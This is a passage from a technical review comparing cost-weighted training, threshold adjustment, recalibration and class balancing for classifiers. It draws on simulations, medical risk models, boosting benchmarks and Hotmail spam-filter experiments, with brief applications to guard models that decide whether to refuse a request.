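Dmochowski and colleagues recommend weighting the likelihood for this purpose. They prove that the weighted loss, which training minimizes in place of the cost of errors, is an upper bound on a smoothed version of that cost. The bound is tight, as they say, for cases that the model gets right, but it is loose for cases that the model gets badly wrong. If the smoothed error on a case is $z$, between 0 and 1, its logarithmic loss is $-\ln(1-z)$, which is 0.105 when $z$ is 0.1 but 4.6 when $z$ is 0.99. A few badly misclassified cases can therefore pull a weighted model away from the line with the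 lowest error cost.

Finding the right direction for the line also takes data. In simulations of the same example with only 10 training cases, turning the line could have reduced the cost a lot, but no method found the right direction reliably. With thousands of cases, minimizing the smoothed cost came close to the best line, but the thresholded model was not much worse because the two differed mostly in low-cost errors.

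Results on real datasets were similar. The cost-sensitive methods gained little on datasets of 306 and 748 cases, while minimizing the smoothed cost visibly reduced the cost on datasets of 19,020 and 32,561. Dmochowski and colleagues argue that when the costly class is rare, the effective sample size is closer to the number of costly examples than to the total. One dataset of brain signals had 41,438 examples, of which only 830 were positive.

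They also tested the methods on a German bank's records of 1,000 loan applicants, with costs that varied from loan to loan. Weighted training earned 19.8 Deutsche Marks per applicant and thresholded maximum likelihood earned 3.0. The standard errors were 14.7 and 18.1, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. A sign test, which counts how often one method beats the other but ignores the margin, did favour weighting.

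Weights can also have no effect. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes, and a common cost-sensitive version penalizes training errors on one class more heavily. Masnadi-Shirazi, Vasconcelos and Iranmehr (2012), in *Cost-sensitive Support Vector Machines*, point out that if a boundary separates the training data perfectly, there are no errors to penalize. When the penalties are high, the boundary therefore stays midway between the classes whatever the weights are. They expect that both the boundary's direction and its threshold will have to change if the classes overlap.

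### One predictor for every cost ratio

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, give an example in which a straight line is the right shape and changing the threshold still fails. Two features range from 0.1 to 1, and the probability of a positive is

$$p = \frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}$$

The system should act when $p \ge t^*$, which happens when $x_2$ is at most $x_1$ times the cost ratio. The ideal boundary is therefore a straight line through the origin with a slope equal to the cost ratio. The slope is 1 when the errors cost the same and 3 when a false negative is three times as bad. For each ratio, some linear classifier matches the ideal boundary exactly, but no single linear score can do so for two different ratios. Recalibrating the score does not help because it cannot change the slope of the line.

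With cost-weighted training, a developer would need a separate linear model for each ratio of error costs. An omnipredictor is a single model that works for a large family of losses. For any loss in the family, its scores can be converted, without more data, into decisions that do about as well as the best function in a reference class, such as the linear functions. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor has this property for convex losses that meet mild conditions. Multicalibration here means that, among cases with about the same score, no function in the reference class correlates with the outcome. Such a correlation would show that the score had left out usable information.

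The omnipredictor in this example is not linear, so the remedy is again a better model. Logistic regression on the logarithms of the features is even simpler than the omnipredictor, and it represents the probabilities exactly because the odds of a positive are $x_1/x_2$.

The theorem does not extend to thresholded functions. A predictor that is multicalibrated for a class of functions can do worse than the best classifier made by thresholding those functions. This matters for refusals because the choice to refuse or answer is a thresholded decision. To get the guarantee, a developer would need multicalibration over the thresholded functions themselves, which is a harder learning problem.

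The guarantee also needs a lot of data when the costs are lopsided. According to *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026), reducing multicalibration error to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. More direct methods for omniprediction need about $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the two error costs add up to 100, a calibration error of 0.01 can add as much as 1 to the cost per request, which is more than the 0.98 for blocking everything in the opening example. Reducing the error to 0.001 lowers that maximum to 0.1. At these rates, that would take roughly a billion examples for multicalibration and a million for omniprediction, ignoring constants.

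Earlier methods with the best rate for multicalibration produced randomized predictors, which could give two identical requests different scores. The best earlier methods without randomness needed about $1/\varepsilon^6$ examples. Noarov and Roth achieve the optimal rate with a fixed function, so a guard built this way would give identical requests the same score.

### Estimating first or training for the decision

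Operations researchers have studied a closely related choice between estimate-then-optimize and integrated training. Estimate-then-optimize means fitting a predictive model and then choosing the best decision under it, as in decision-time adjustment. Integrated training means choosing the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the training data. Cost-weighted training falls between the two because it still fits probabilities but includes the costs in the loss.

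Integrated training can use data inefficiently, even though it sounds better suited to the purpose. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020), whose theory includes classification as a special case, gives an example with one feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The cost of acting equals the feature plus noise, and each method must estimate the cutoff below which the system should act. With $n$ examples, the regret of estimate-then-optimize shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the regret of integrated training shrank at about $1/n^{2/3}$ in simulations. A hundred times more data would therefore cut the regret by a factor of 100 under estimate-then-optimize and by a factor of about 22 under integrated training.

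The difference arises because integrated training uses only the decisions that each cutoff implies. All cutoffs between two neighbouring observations imply the same decisions on the training data, so integrated training provides no basis for choosing among them. Estimate-then-optimize also uses what the model implies about the size of each cost.

These rates assume a well-specified model. If the model is wrong, integrated training still approaches the best decisions the model can express, but estimate-then-optimize may not. Hu and colleagues tested this on a route-finding problem with 40 road segments, using a tractable substitute for integrated training. Estimating first did better with the correct model. Integrated training did better with a linear model that was too simple, although its routes could still be poor. With a flexible model, estimating first again did better and came close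 to its results with the correct model. When a flexible model is available, using it may be a better remedy than training for the decision.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove a similar result for problems with smooth costs, such as how much stock to order. With enough data, estimate-then-optimize is less likely than integrated training to exceed any given level of regret if the model is well specified, but more likely if it is misspecified. Intuitively, maximum likelihood extracts as much information about the parameters as the data allow, which helps only if some parameter values make the model correct.

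Taken literally, that theorem means the better method changes as soon as the model is wrong by any amount, and nearly every real model is a little wrong. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) give a more gradual comparison for finite samples. The result depends mainly on how much more regret the maximum-likelihood fit would have than the best available fit if both had unlimited data. Integrated training tends to have lower regret when this gap is large, but estimating first is less likely to produce very large regret when the model is nearly right.

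To see how the gap and the sample size interact, suppose estimating first has a permanent excess cost of 0.01 from misspecification plus an estimation error of $1/n$, while integrated training has no permanent excess cost but an error of $1/n^{2/3}$.

| Training examples | Excess cost, estimating first | Excess cost, integrated training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
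| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Integrated training overtakes changing the threshold at around 850 examples, but would need far more if the permanent excess were 0.001. The theorems by Elmachtoub and colleagues assume decisions that vary continuously, so they apply only by analogy to a choice between refusing and answering.

Estimating first can also fail because it estimates the wrong quantities. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2022) considers problems in which several predictions combine to give one cost. It constructs cases where predicting the average of each quantity separately is arbitrarily worse than integrated training, and others where separate prediction is optimal. The difference depends largely on how the quantities are correlated.

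A guard could have this problem if it multiplied a predicted chance of bad intent by a predicted amount of damage. Suppose 1% of senders mean harm, and the average sender could do 10 units of damage. Multiplying gives an expected harm of 0.1, but if the senders who mean harm are also unusually skilled and could do 100 units each, the actual expected harm is 1. A new threshold would not reliably correct this, because the error varies between kinds of request. The developer should instead train the guard to predict expected harm directly. The usual comparison of costs then works again.

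## Simulations and benchmark comparisons of the two approaches

Researchers can check the proofs' predictions with simulations or real data. In a simulation, they invent a population whose true probabilities they know and draw thousands of training sets from it. They can then measure how far a model's scores are from the true probabilities and how much the results vary between training sets. The invented populations are simple, though, often a handful of bell-shaped variables. Benchmarks use real data, with its oddities, but nobody knows the true probability for any case. Most of the benchmark datasets in these comparisons are also fairly small tables, which are very different from the text that a guard model reads.

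### Resampling with logistic regression

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) studied logistic regression on both simulated and real data. The real data came from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour, which was malignant in 20% of cases. The model estimated the chance of malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's largest diameter and the number of small outgrowths on it. A hospital could use this estimate to decide which patients to refer to a specialist surgeon.

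The researchers trained the model on 2,695 of the women, 518 of them with cancer, and tested it on the other 674. They used the training data either as collected or after balancing the classes in one of three ways. Random undersampling discards benign cases until the two classes are the same size. Random oversampling duplicates malignant cases instead, and SMOTE creates new malignant cases by interpolating between similar existing ones.

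Balancing did not help the model rank the patients. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 or 0.80 in every version. Balancing changed which errors the model made at a threshold of one half, but moving the threshold had the same effect. In the table below, the total cost covers the 140 malignant and 534 benign tumours in the test set and counts a missed cancer as 4.2 false alarms.

| Training data | Threshold | Cancers caught | Benign tumours cleared | Total cost |
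|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.5 | 31% | 96% | 427 |
| As collected | 0.192 | 71% | 76% | 299 |
| Undersampled | 0.5 | 71% | 74% | 309 |
| Oversampled | 0.5 | 70% | 77% | 299 |
| SMOTE | 0.5 | 69% | 78% | 300 |

The threshold of 0.192 is the share of malignant tumours in the training data. It is the right threshold if a missed cancer is 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm, which is also the ratio of benign to malignant tumours in the data. Balancing the classes therefore sets the cost ratio equal to the class ratio, even if doctors would choose a different one. If only 1% of the tumours had been malignant, the same procedure would have set the cost ratio at 99.

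The balanced models' probabilities were much too high. The calibration intercept is the amount that must be added to a model's log-odds to make them right on average, so a negative value means the model overestimates risk. For ordinary logistic regression, the intercept was 0.06 with the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing, so the balanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly 4. The weighting formula predicts a factor of 4.2, or an intercept of −1.44.

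An error of that size matters if a doctor reads the score as a probability. A score of 30% from a balanced model corresponds to a real risk of about 9%, so a hospital that meant to refer women at 30% risk would refer many whose risk is far lower. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the harm using net benefit, which counts the cancers a model catches and subtracts its false alarms, weighted according to the threshold. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better than using them.

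The researchers simulated 24 populations, varying the size of the training set (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (3, 6, 12 or 24) and the share of patients with the disease (1%, 10% or 30%). They drew 2,000 training sets from each population and tested every model on 100,000 new cases. Balancing never raised the median area under the ROC curve. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when the disease was rare and there were many predictors. With 2,500 patients, 1% of them ill, undersampling leaves about 25 ill and 25 healthy people to train on. With 24 predictors, this reduced the area from 0.69 to 0.59.

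When 1% of patients were ill, the models trained on the original data typically identified none of the ill patients at a threshold of 50%. With 5,000 patients and six predictors, the same model correctly classified 69% of ill patients and 68% of healthy patients when the threshold was lowered to 1%. The models trained on balanced data correctly classified 66% to 68% of ill patients and 67% to 70% of healthy patients.

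Recalibration repaired most of the damage to the probabilities. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues added one constant, estimated from the original data, to each balanced model's log-odds, and the median intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03. They name one exception, the logistic regression with 24 predictors and about 50 patients. In 62% of those runs, the predictors separated the ill from the healthy perfectly, so the fitting procedure had no finite solution.

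A single constant cannot correct scores that are too extreme (too close to 0 or 1), which a calibration slope below 1 indicates. In the population with 24 predictors and 1% ill, penalized logistic regression had a median slope of 1.07 on the original data, 0.32 after oversampling and 0.29 after SMOTE. The slopes probably fell because copies of the same patient ended up in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to choose the penalty, which hid the harm from overfitting. The models still ranked patients almost as well, so a threshold chosen by experiment would still have worked.

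The simulated outcomes followed a logistic curve, so the model had the right form. Cost-weighted training provably gains nothing in that case, and in the simulations it still gained nothing with a few thousand examples. The simulations cannot show what happens when the model has the wrong form or learns in a different way.

### Simulations with more flexible models

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, which shares two authors with the earlier study. They compared six learning methods, including support vector machines, random forests (which average many decision trees) and XGBoost (which adds up many small trees). They trained each method on the original data and on data balanced in four ways. They simulated 18 populations, with 2,000 training sets for each. The two classes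 differed in spread as well as average, so the true log-odds were curved and a plain logistic regression was slightly misspecified.

In all 18 populations, the models trained on the original data were, on average, at least as well calibrated as those trained on balanced data. The effect of balancing on ranking depended on the learner. The table gives the median area under the ROC curve for a population with eight predictors and 2% positive cases, or about 36 positives among 1,797 training cases.

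| Learner | Original data | Undersampled | Oversampled | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The support vector machine is an exception to the pattern. Undersampling raised its area under the curve from 0.71 to 0.84, which changing the threshold could not have done. The random forest also improved. But undersampling only brought the support vector machine level with a logistic regression trained on the original data, so a developer who compared learners before resampling would not have needed it. The researchers tuned the support vector machine less thoroughly than the forest, though they doubt that more tuning would change the effect of balancing.

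They repeated the comparison with records from an intensive care unit, predicting which patients would die within 90 days, as about 17% did. They trained on 976 patients and tested on 33,122. Every balanced model overestimated the risk, and balancing worsened the ranking of patients for every learner except the support vector machine, whose ranking improved slightly. The random forest trained on the original data ranked the patients best.

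Carriero and colleagues report that recalibration often could not restore the balanced models' calibration. But they adjusted only the intercept, so scores that were too extreme stayed that way, as with the oversampled support vector machine, which had a slope of 0.14. Adjusting the slope as well, or using isotonic regression, might have improved calibration more. After intercept correction, the undersampled support vector machine and random forest sometimes did slightly better in both ranking and calibration, so the case against balancing is weaker for these learners than for logistic regression.

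With trees, it is also harder to undo the effect of undersampling by formula. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) tested the standard correction, which adjusts predictions using the share of negatives kept. It was unsuitable for balanced random forests, a variant that balances the classes itself. With a standard random forest, the corrected model's average prediction varied with the sampling rate and the number of predictors available at each split. The method's inventors had shown that it works for several classifiers, including a random forest, so it does not always fail. A developer who undersamples should check the corrected predictions against fresh data.

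*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is more favourable to SMOTE. It compared resampling and class weights in two kinds of tree ensemble on five datasets, with 1.9 to 70 negatives per positive. The damage from undersampling grew steeply with the imbalance. SMOTE harmed calibration only a little, and the paper concludes that its gains in ranking typically justify this. The simulations of XGBoost disagree, since SMOTE reduced the area under the curve from 0.82 to 0.78 in them. Five datasets are too few to settle the matter, but if SMOTE does improve ranking, recalibrating afterwards could keep the gain and remove much of the harm.

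All these studies examined balancing, which sets one particular cost ratio, so they do not directly test training with a ratio chosen to reflect the costs of the errors.

### Fifteen kinds of boosting

Boosting trains a sequence of simple classifiers, giving more weight each time to the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. It then combines them in a vote in which the more accurate classifiers count for more. The best-known version is AdaBoost. In *Cost-sensitive boosting algorithms*, Nikolaou, Edakunni and colleagues (2016) counted 15 variants of AdaBoost published since 1997 that build in unequal costs, each presented as the best.

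They first examined what the variants optimize and found that some do not apply the costs they are given. AdaC2, for example, multiplies the weights by the costs in every round of training, so the effect compounds. If a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive, after ten rounds the algorithm treats it as $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as bad.

Others reverse the effect of the costs partway through training. CSAda gives an example a loss of $e^{-cm}$, where $c$ is the cost of misclassifying it and $m$ is the margin, which is positive when the current vote is correct and grows with the vote's confidence. For a misclassified example with a margin of −1, the loss is 7.4 when the cost is 2 and 2.7 when it is 1, as intended. For a correctly classified example with a margin of 1, the loss is 0.14 when the cost is 2 and 0.37 when it is 1. The algorithm then gives more weight to the lower-cost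 class, and margin theory suggests that this will hurt its performance on new cases.

Three methods passed all the theoretical tests. AdaMEC is ordinary AdaBoost with a threshold set by the costs. CGAda applies the costs once, as starting weights on the training examples, and AsymAda spreads them evenly over the rounds. In theory all three aim at the same answer, but they inherit AdaBoost's uncalibrated scores. The researchers therefore added a version of each with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. They set aside a third of the training data to fit the curve.

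Nikolaou and colleagues ranked 15 methods, including these three calibrated versions, on 18 public datasets. They balanced the classes so that only the costs were unequal, then tested 21 cost ratios, from a false negative being 100 times worse than a false positive to the reverse. They repeated each test with 30 random splits of the data.

The calibrated versions of AdaMEC, CGAda and AsymAda ranked above the uncalibrated versions. Calibrated AsymAda, which builds costs into training, ranked first, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers gave all three methods the same number of simple classifiers. Before that, AsymAda had always used all 100 it was allowed, while the other two usually stopped at about 40. The researchers found no clear winner, although thresholded AdaBoost had the best average rank at 10 of the 11 cost ratios they show.

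Calibration was essential to that result. Uncalibrated AdaBoost with the theoretical threshold ranked below other methods when one error was more than about twice as bad as the other. At ratios of about 9 or more, CSB2, a variant that puts the costs into training, ranked second of the four methods compared in detail, behind calibrated AdaBoost. CSB2 tends to assign every case to the costlier class, which is a poor policy when the costs are similar but often close to the best one when they are very unequal.

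Calibrated AdaBoost did slightly worse than its rivals when the two error costs were equal, because a third of its training data was set aside for calibration. The difference was barely detectable on most datasets, and reusing the data through cross-validation should reduce it. Its lead was clearest on the larger datasets, which had enough data to estimate the probabilities well.

The overall ranking may favour calibration somewhat, because Nikolaou and colleagues averaged each method's loss over all the cost ratios, and that average approximates the Brier score, a standard measure of how good probabilities are. The results for individual ratios are more relevant to a developer whose cost ratio is known and fixed. At unequal costs, those results also favoured calibrated AdaBoost on nearly all the datasets.

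### Costs that vary from case to case

In the studies so far, every false negative cost the same. In many businesses the cost depends on the case, as with the bank in an earlier section that needed a different threshold for each card payment. In a simpler version of that example, investigating a payment costs 10 and missing a fraud costs the amount stolen, $A$, so the bank should investigate when

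$$p \ge \frac{10}{A}$$

It should investigate a payment of 50 if the chance of fraud is at least 20%, and a payment of 1,000 if the chance is at least 1%.

The ideal boundary between payments the bank should investigate and those it should let through can be drawn on a chart where each payment is a point, the chance of fraud increases from left to right, and the amount increases from bottom to top. If all frauds cost the same, the boundary is a vertical line, and changing the cost ratio shifts it left or right. If a fraud costs the amount stolen, the boundary slopes, because the bank should investigate large payments at a much lower chance of fraud than small ones. With logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight diagonal line. No single threshold on the probability can reproduce this sloped boundary.

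A developer can get the sloping boundary by training an ordinary model and calculating a threshold for each payment. The developer can also weight each training example by its own cost, so that a fixed threshold of one half produces the sloping boundary. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, using nine public datasets on fraud, direct marketing, customer cancellations and credit scoring. Each dataset had between 7,032 and 590,540 cases, of which between 0.16% and 27% were positive.

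They trained logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted trees with three different losses: the ordinary logarithmic loss, that loss weighted by the cost of each error, and the expected cost, which treats the score as the probability that the system acts. They combined each of the nine models with nine decision rules. The table shows results for three of the rules, averaged over the datasets. Savings are measured against acting on every case or acting on none, whichever had the lower cost. A perfect model would have savings of 1, and negative savings mean that the model had a higher cost than that policy.

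| Learner | Training loss | Threshold of one half | One threshold from average costs | A threshold for each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Logistic regression | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | Weighted | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
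| Neural network | Expected cost | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Boosted trees | Ordinary | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees | Weighted | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Boosted trees | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Ordinary training with a separate threshold for each case gave the best results, with average savings of 0.41 for both the neural network and the boosted trees. The weighted network with a threshold of one half saved 0.40. Savings varied widely between datasets. With a threshold of one half, the models trained with costs saved an average of 0.66 on one of the fraud datasets and lost slightly on one of the marketing datasets. A difference of 0.01 in the overall average is therefore weak evidence for either approach.

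Combining weighted training with a threshold for each case counts the costs twice, which cut the weighted network's savings from 0.40 to 0.13. Recalibrating its scores first brought savings back to 0.36, by recovering something close to the true probabilities. Training with costs had badly distorted the probabilities of all six models, but recalibration mostly corrected them. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.13 and 0.24 before recalibration and 0.07 or 0.08 afterwards, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary models without any correction.

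Logistic regression is the exception that Vanderschueren and colleagues point out. With a threshold for each case, it saved 0.36 after ordinary training and 0.38 after training on the expected cost. One would expect this from the theory of misspecified models. A more flexible learner was still the best choice, because the ordinary network and boosted trees saved 0.41.

Models trained on the expected cost were also the least sensitive to the decision rule. Boosted trees trained this way saved between 0.38 and 0.39 under all three rules in the table, while ordinary boosted trees saved between 0.13 and 0.41. If the people who deploy a model are likely to leave its threshold at one half, training the costs into the model protects them from a large loss of savings.

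A more important exception in the table is that cost-trained models save more for operators who can use only one threshold. Ordinary training with a single threshold based on average costs saved 0.29 with logistic regression and 0.35 with each of the other two learners. At a fixed threshold of one half, the better cost-trained model saved 0.38 with logistic regression and 0.40 and 0.38 with the other two. Training had given those models a sloping boundary, which a single threshold on ordinary probabilities cannot provide. When the researchers replaced the individual costs in training with averages, the weighted network's savings at one half fell from 0.40 to 0.35, so most of its advantage came from training on individual costs.

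A bank can avoid this problem because it can see the amount of each payment before deciding. The operator of a guard model usually cannot look up how much damage an answer would do. If the developers can estimate the damage for past examples, they can weight the examples by those estimates, and the guard may learn which requests deserve extra caution. They could also train the guard to predict expected harm directly, as suggested in the previous section. The comparisons on the nine datasets do not cover that option, because the cost tables supplied the costs at decision time.

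## Spam filter experiments at very low false-positive rates

Losing a good message to a spam filter (a false positive) is usually worse than letting spam through (a false negative). Operators therefore choose a low false-positive rate and try to catch as much spam as possible at that rate. In *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) showed that training a filter specifically for low false-positive rates can catch more spam than training it the ordinary way and then changing the threshold. They compared the filters at equal false-positive rates, so differences in threshold cannot explain the result.

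### The Hotmail data

Every day, Microsoft asked more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers to label a copy of a message addressed to them as good or spam. Yih and colleagues trained their filters on 765,000 of these messages, 5,000 from each day between July and November 2005, and tested them on 150,000 messages from the first half of December. The filters used only words from the subject line and body that occurred at least three times in the training data.

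Roughly 3% of the labels were wrong. Some volunteers had marked viruses or phishing messages as good. In other cases nobody could tell which label was right, because 20%, 50% or 80% of the people who received an identical message called it spam. Some recipients may have signed up for a newsletter that others never asked for.

At false-positive rates of 3% or less, most of the apparent false positives in the Hotmail data were labelling mistakes. Yih and colleagues plotted rates from about 2% to 14%, which they considered realistic for one component of a larger system that moves mail to a junk folder. Song, Kołcz and Giles (2009), in *Better Naive Bayes classification for high-precision spam detection*, put the acceptable rate for a spam filter at about 0.5% or less. The Hotmail results are weak evidence about rates that low.

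### Two ways to train for few false positives

One method counts every good message ten times in training. With an ideal learner, this would shift the scores so that 50% corresponded to a true spam probability of 91%, but it would not change the ROC curve.

The other method trains a specialist filter on suspicious mail only. At a low false-positive rate, a filter flags only the messages that look most like spam. An ordinary note from a friend is in no danger, and spam that closely resembles such a note will get through anyway. Yih and colleagues remove both kinds from the specialist's training data, as follows:

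1. Split the training messages into ten equal parts. Train a filter on nine parts and score the tenth, repeating this until every message has a score from a filter that did not train on it.
2. Keep the messages that score above a cutoff. In the experiment, about 20% of good mail scored above it.
3. Train a general filter on all the messages and a specialist filter on the ones kept.
4. Score each new message with the general filter. If the score is below the cutoff, use it. Otherwise, use the specialist's score.

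The ten-way split matters because the filters were almost perfect on their own training data. Without the split, they would have identified hardly any difficult messages to pass on.

The specialist can have a higher false-positive rate than the general filter. Suppose 1,000 good messages arrive and 200 of them score above the cutoff and go to the specialist. An operator who accepts an overall false-positive rate of 5% can lose 50 good messages, which is 25% of those 200. The specialist can therefore operate nearer the middle of the range of false-positive rates, where ordinary training works better.

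This method needs no cost ratio, and in principle it leaves the probabilities intact. Whether a message passes the cutoff depends only on its words, so among messages with the same words, the share of spam is the same before and after the selection. An ideal learner would gain nothing from either method. (Cascades of guard models, which a later section covers, also pass suspicious cases to a further classifier.)

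### Less spam missed at the same false-positive rate

Yih and colleagues tried both methods with logistic regression and Naive Bayes. The table gives the approximate reduction in missed spam compared with ordinary training at the same false-positive rate.

| Training method | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Good mail counted ten times | 18% | 10% |
| General and specialist filters | 18% | 25% |
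| Both methods together | Slightly over 20% | Up to 40% |

If an ordinary filter missed 300 of 1,000 spam messages, a 20% reduction in misses would leave 240 and a 40% reduction would leave 180, without any increase in lost good mail. The 40% reduction applies only to part of the Naive Bayes curve.

At false-positive rates below 6%, the strictest settings in the experiment, adding class weights to the specialist method no longer helped. The combination did about as well as the specialist method alone when used with logistic regression, and worse when used with Naive Bayes.

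With 150,000 test messages, gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Yih and colleagues report similar improvements with Hotmail's full set of features, many of them proprietary. But the results come from one email service, one class weight and one cutoff. The operator still had to choose a threshold after training, so the experiment supports training for the costly error as an addition to setting a threshold, not as a replacement for it.

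### Rotation of the boundary

Logistic regression in effect gives each word a number of points and adds them up. Changing the threshold changes the total a message needs to count as spam. Weighting can also change the points of one word relative to another, which reorders the messages and rotates the boundary between good mail and spam. In a two-feature example that Yih and colleagues drew, the boundary was horizontal when both classes counted equally and diagonal when good examples counted much more.

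Rotation helps when no single set of points suits all mail, which is the problem described earlier of fitting a straight boundary to curved data. For example, the general Hotmail filter treated "unsubscribe" and "click" as stronger signs of spam than the specialist did. Yih and colleagues suggest this is because commercial newsletters contain these words too. The words help separate bulk mail from personal mail but are less useful for separating spam from newsletters, which is closer to the specialist's task.

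A short calculation shows where weighting moves the model's attention. Let $p$ be the probability that a message is spam and $w$ the weight on good mail. Near the best fit, the loss from a small error in the message's log-odds is proportional to

$$\frac{w\,p(1-p)}{p + w(1-p)}$$

This is largest at $p = 50\%$ without weighting and at 76% with $w = 10$. The weighted model therefore fits suspicious messages more closely, but 76% is still below the 91% threshold that a cost ratio of ten implies.

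### Weaker regularization

Naive Bayes cannot benefit from rotation in this way, because counting every good message ten times does not change the relative frequency of each word in good mail. Elkan argues for this reason that rebalancing has little effect on Bayesian classifiers.

That argument leaves out regularization, which keeps a model from relying too heavily on a few examples. Naive Bayes filters commonly add one to every word count, so that a word absent from the training data does not get a probability of zero. Yih and colleagues work through a case with ten good messages, in which word A never occurs and word B occurs once:

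| | Word A | Word B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mail counted once | 1/11 | 2/11 | 2 |
| Good mail counted ten times | 1/101 | 11/101 | 11 |

After weighting, a single occurrence of a word in good mail multiplies its estimated frequency there by 11 instead of 2, because the one added to each count is now small compared with the counts. A rare word that has appeared in one good message can then do much more to keep another good message out of the junk folder.

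The estimated frequencies of common words hardly change. If a word occurs in 500 of 1,000 good messages, its estimated frequency is about 50% either way. But most words in a large collection of email are rare, and Song and colleagues counted 2.6 million distinct features in the Hotmail data.

In logistic regression, regularization pulls every word's points towards zero. Copying each good message ten times gives good mail more weight relative to that pull, so the points for its words can move further from zero. Logistic regression can therefore gain from weaker regularization as well as from rotation.

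### Would a better model have removed the gain?

For Naive Bayes, better regularization could have replaced the weighting. Adding 0.1 to the counts for good mail, instead of 1, gives word B a frequency of 1.1/10.1, which equals the weighted filter's 11/101. The frequencies match for every other word too, so an unweighted filter with this setting would rank all messages in the same order as the weighted filter. A developer who tuned the added constant separately for each class could match the weighted filter and perhaps beat it.

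For logistic regression, Yih and colleagues do not report tuning the regularization strength, so their results do not show how much of the 18% came from rotation and how much from weaker regularization.

*Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* (Kołcz and Yih, 2007) improved the basic Naive Bayes filter by deriving a correction for message length and a way of weighting words, and tested both on three large email collections. Song and colleagues used the length correction throughout when they retested the specialist method. On two public spam collections, the specialist method gave no obvious improvement over a simple Naive Bayes filter with the correction.

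On the Hotmail data, the specialist method was the best of the filters compared at false-positive rates between 7% and 12%, but the share of spam it caught fell sharply at rates below 5%. Song and colleagues scored each filter by its area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 10%, scaled so that a perfect filter scores 1. The specialist method scored 0.586 and a single Naive Bayes filter with a new word-weighting formula scored 0.587, so improving the basic model helped about as much as using the specialist method.

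The fall below 5% conflicts with the original experiment, in which the specialist method did best at the lowest rates. The two versions started from different Naive Bayes filters, which may explain the difference. Label errors may also have contributed. If 3% of the mail labelled good is really spam, and nearly all of that spam scores above the cutoff, it makes up about 15% of the "good" mail the specialist trains on.

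Training on part of the data still seemed to help with the better filter. Song and colleagues built a version with one specialist model for suspicious mail and another for the rest, and chose the two thresholds together. It scored 0.613 on the Hotmail data, compared with 0.591 for their best single filter, and showed smaller gains on the public collections. The improvement was not statistically significant across the three datasets. They also added synthetic examples of the rarer class before training the specialist models, which may account for some of the gain.

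A more flexible model might also remove the gain. In *Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Class Probability Estimation*, Shen (2005) designed training losses that concentrate on cases near the decision threshold. On the German loan data, one of these losses cut a linear model's average cost per applicant from 0.57 to 0.50, while another barely helped. When Shen fitted boosted trees to the same data, the ordinary loss did better than both after about 20 rounds.

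Shen's simulation supports the same conclusion. The tailored losses reduced the cost-weighted error by about two percentage points with trees that make only one split, but the advantage disappeared with trees of depth three. However, the linear model with a tailored loss beat the boosted trees on the 1,000 loan applicants, so a more flexible model is not always the better remedy.

A spam filter that uses combinations of words could learn that "unsubscribe" is weak evidence of spam in a message that otherwise looks like a newsletter, so it should benefit less from rotation. It could still benefit from a change in regularization, especially where examples of some kind of good mail are scarce.

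### The best training weight may differ from the cost ratio

Yih and colleagues chose a weight of ten and used it at every false-positive rate. Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz (2006), in *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers*, asked which weight an operator should use when the costs are known. They devised a way to train a support vector machine at every cost ratio with about as much computation as training it once. They then compared three linear classifiers on 11 datasets, at 1,000 cost settings each. They trained the first at the true cost ratio. For the second, they kept the direction of the first classifier's boundary but chose the threshold by cross-validation. For the third, they chose both the training ratio and the threshold by cross-validation.

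Choosing a new threshold helped even after training at the true ratio. It significantly reduced the cost on eight of the 11 datasets, at between 3% and 91% of the cost settings. Also choosing the training ratio, which rotates the boundary, reduced the cost significantly further at up to 26% of the settings, depending on the dataset. It made no detectable difference at most settings, but is still worth trying.

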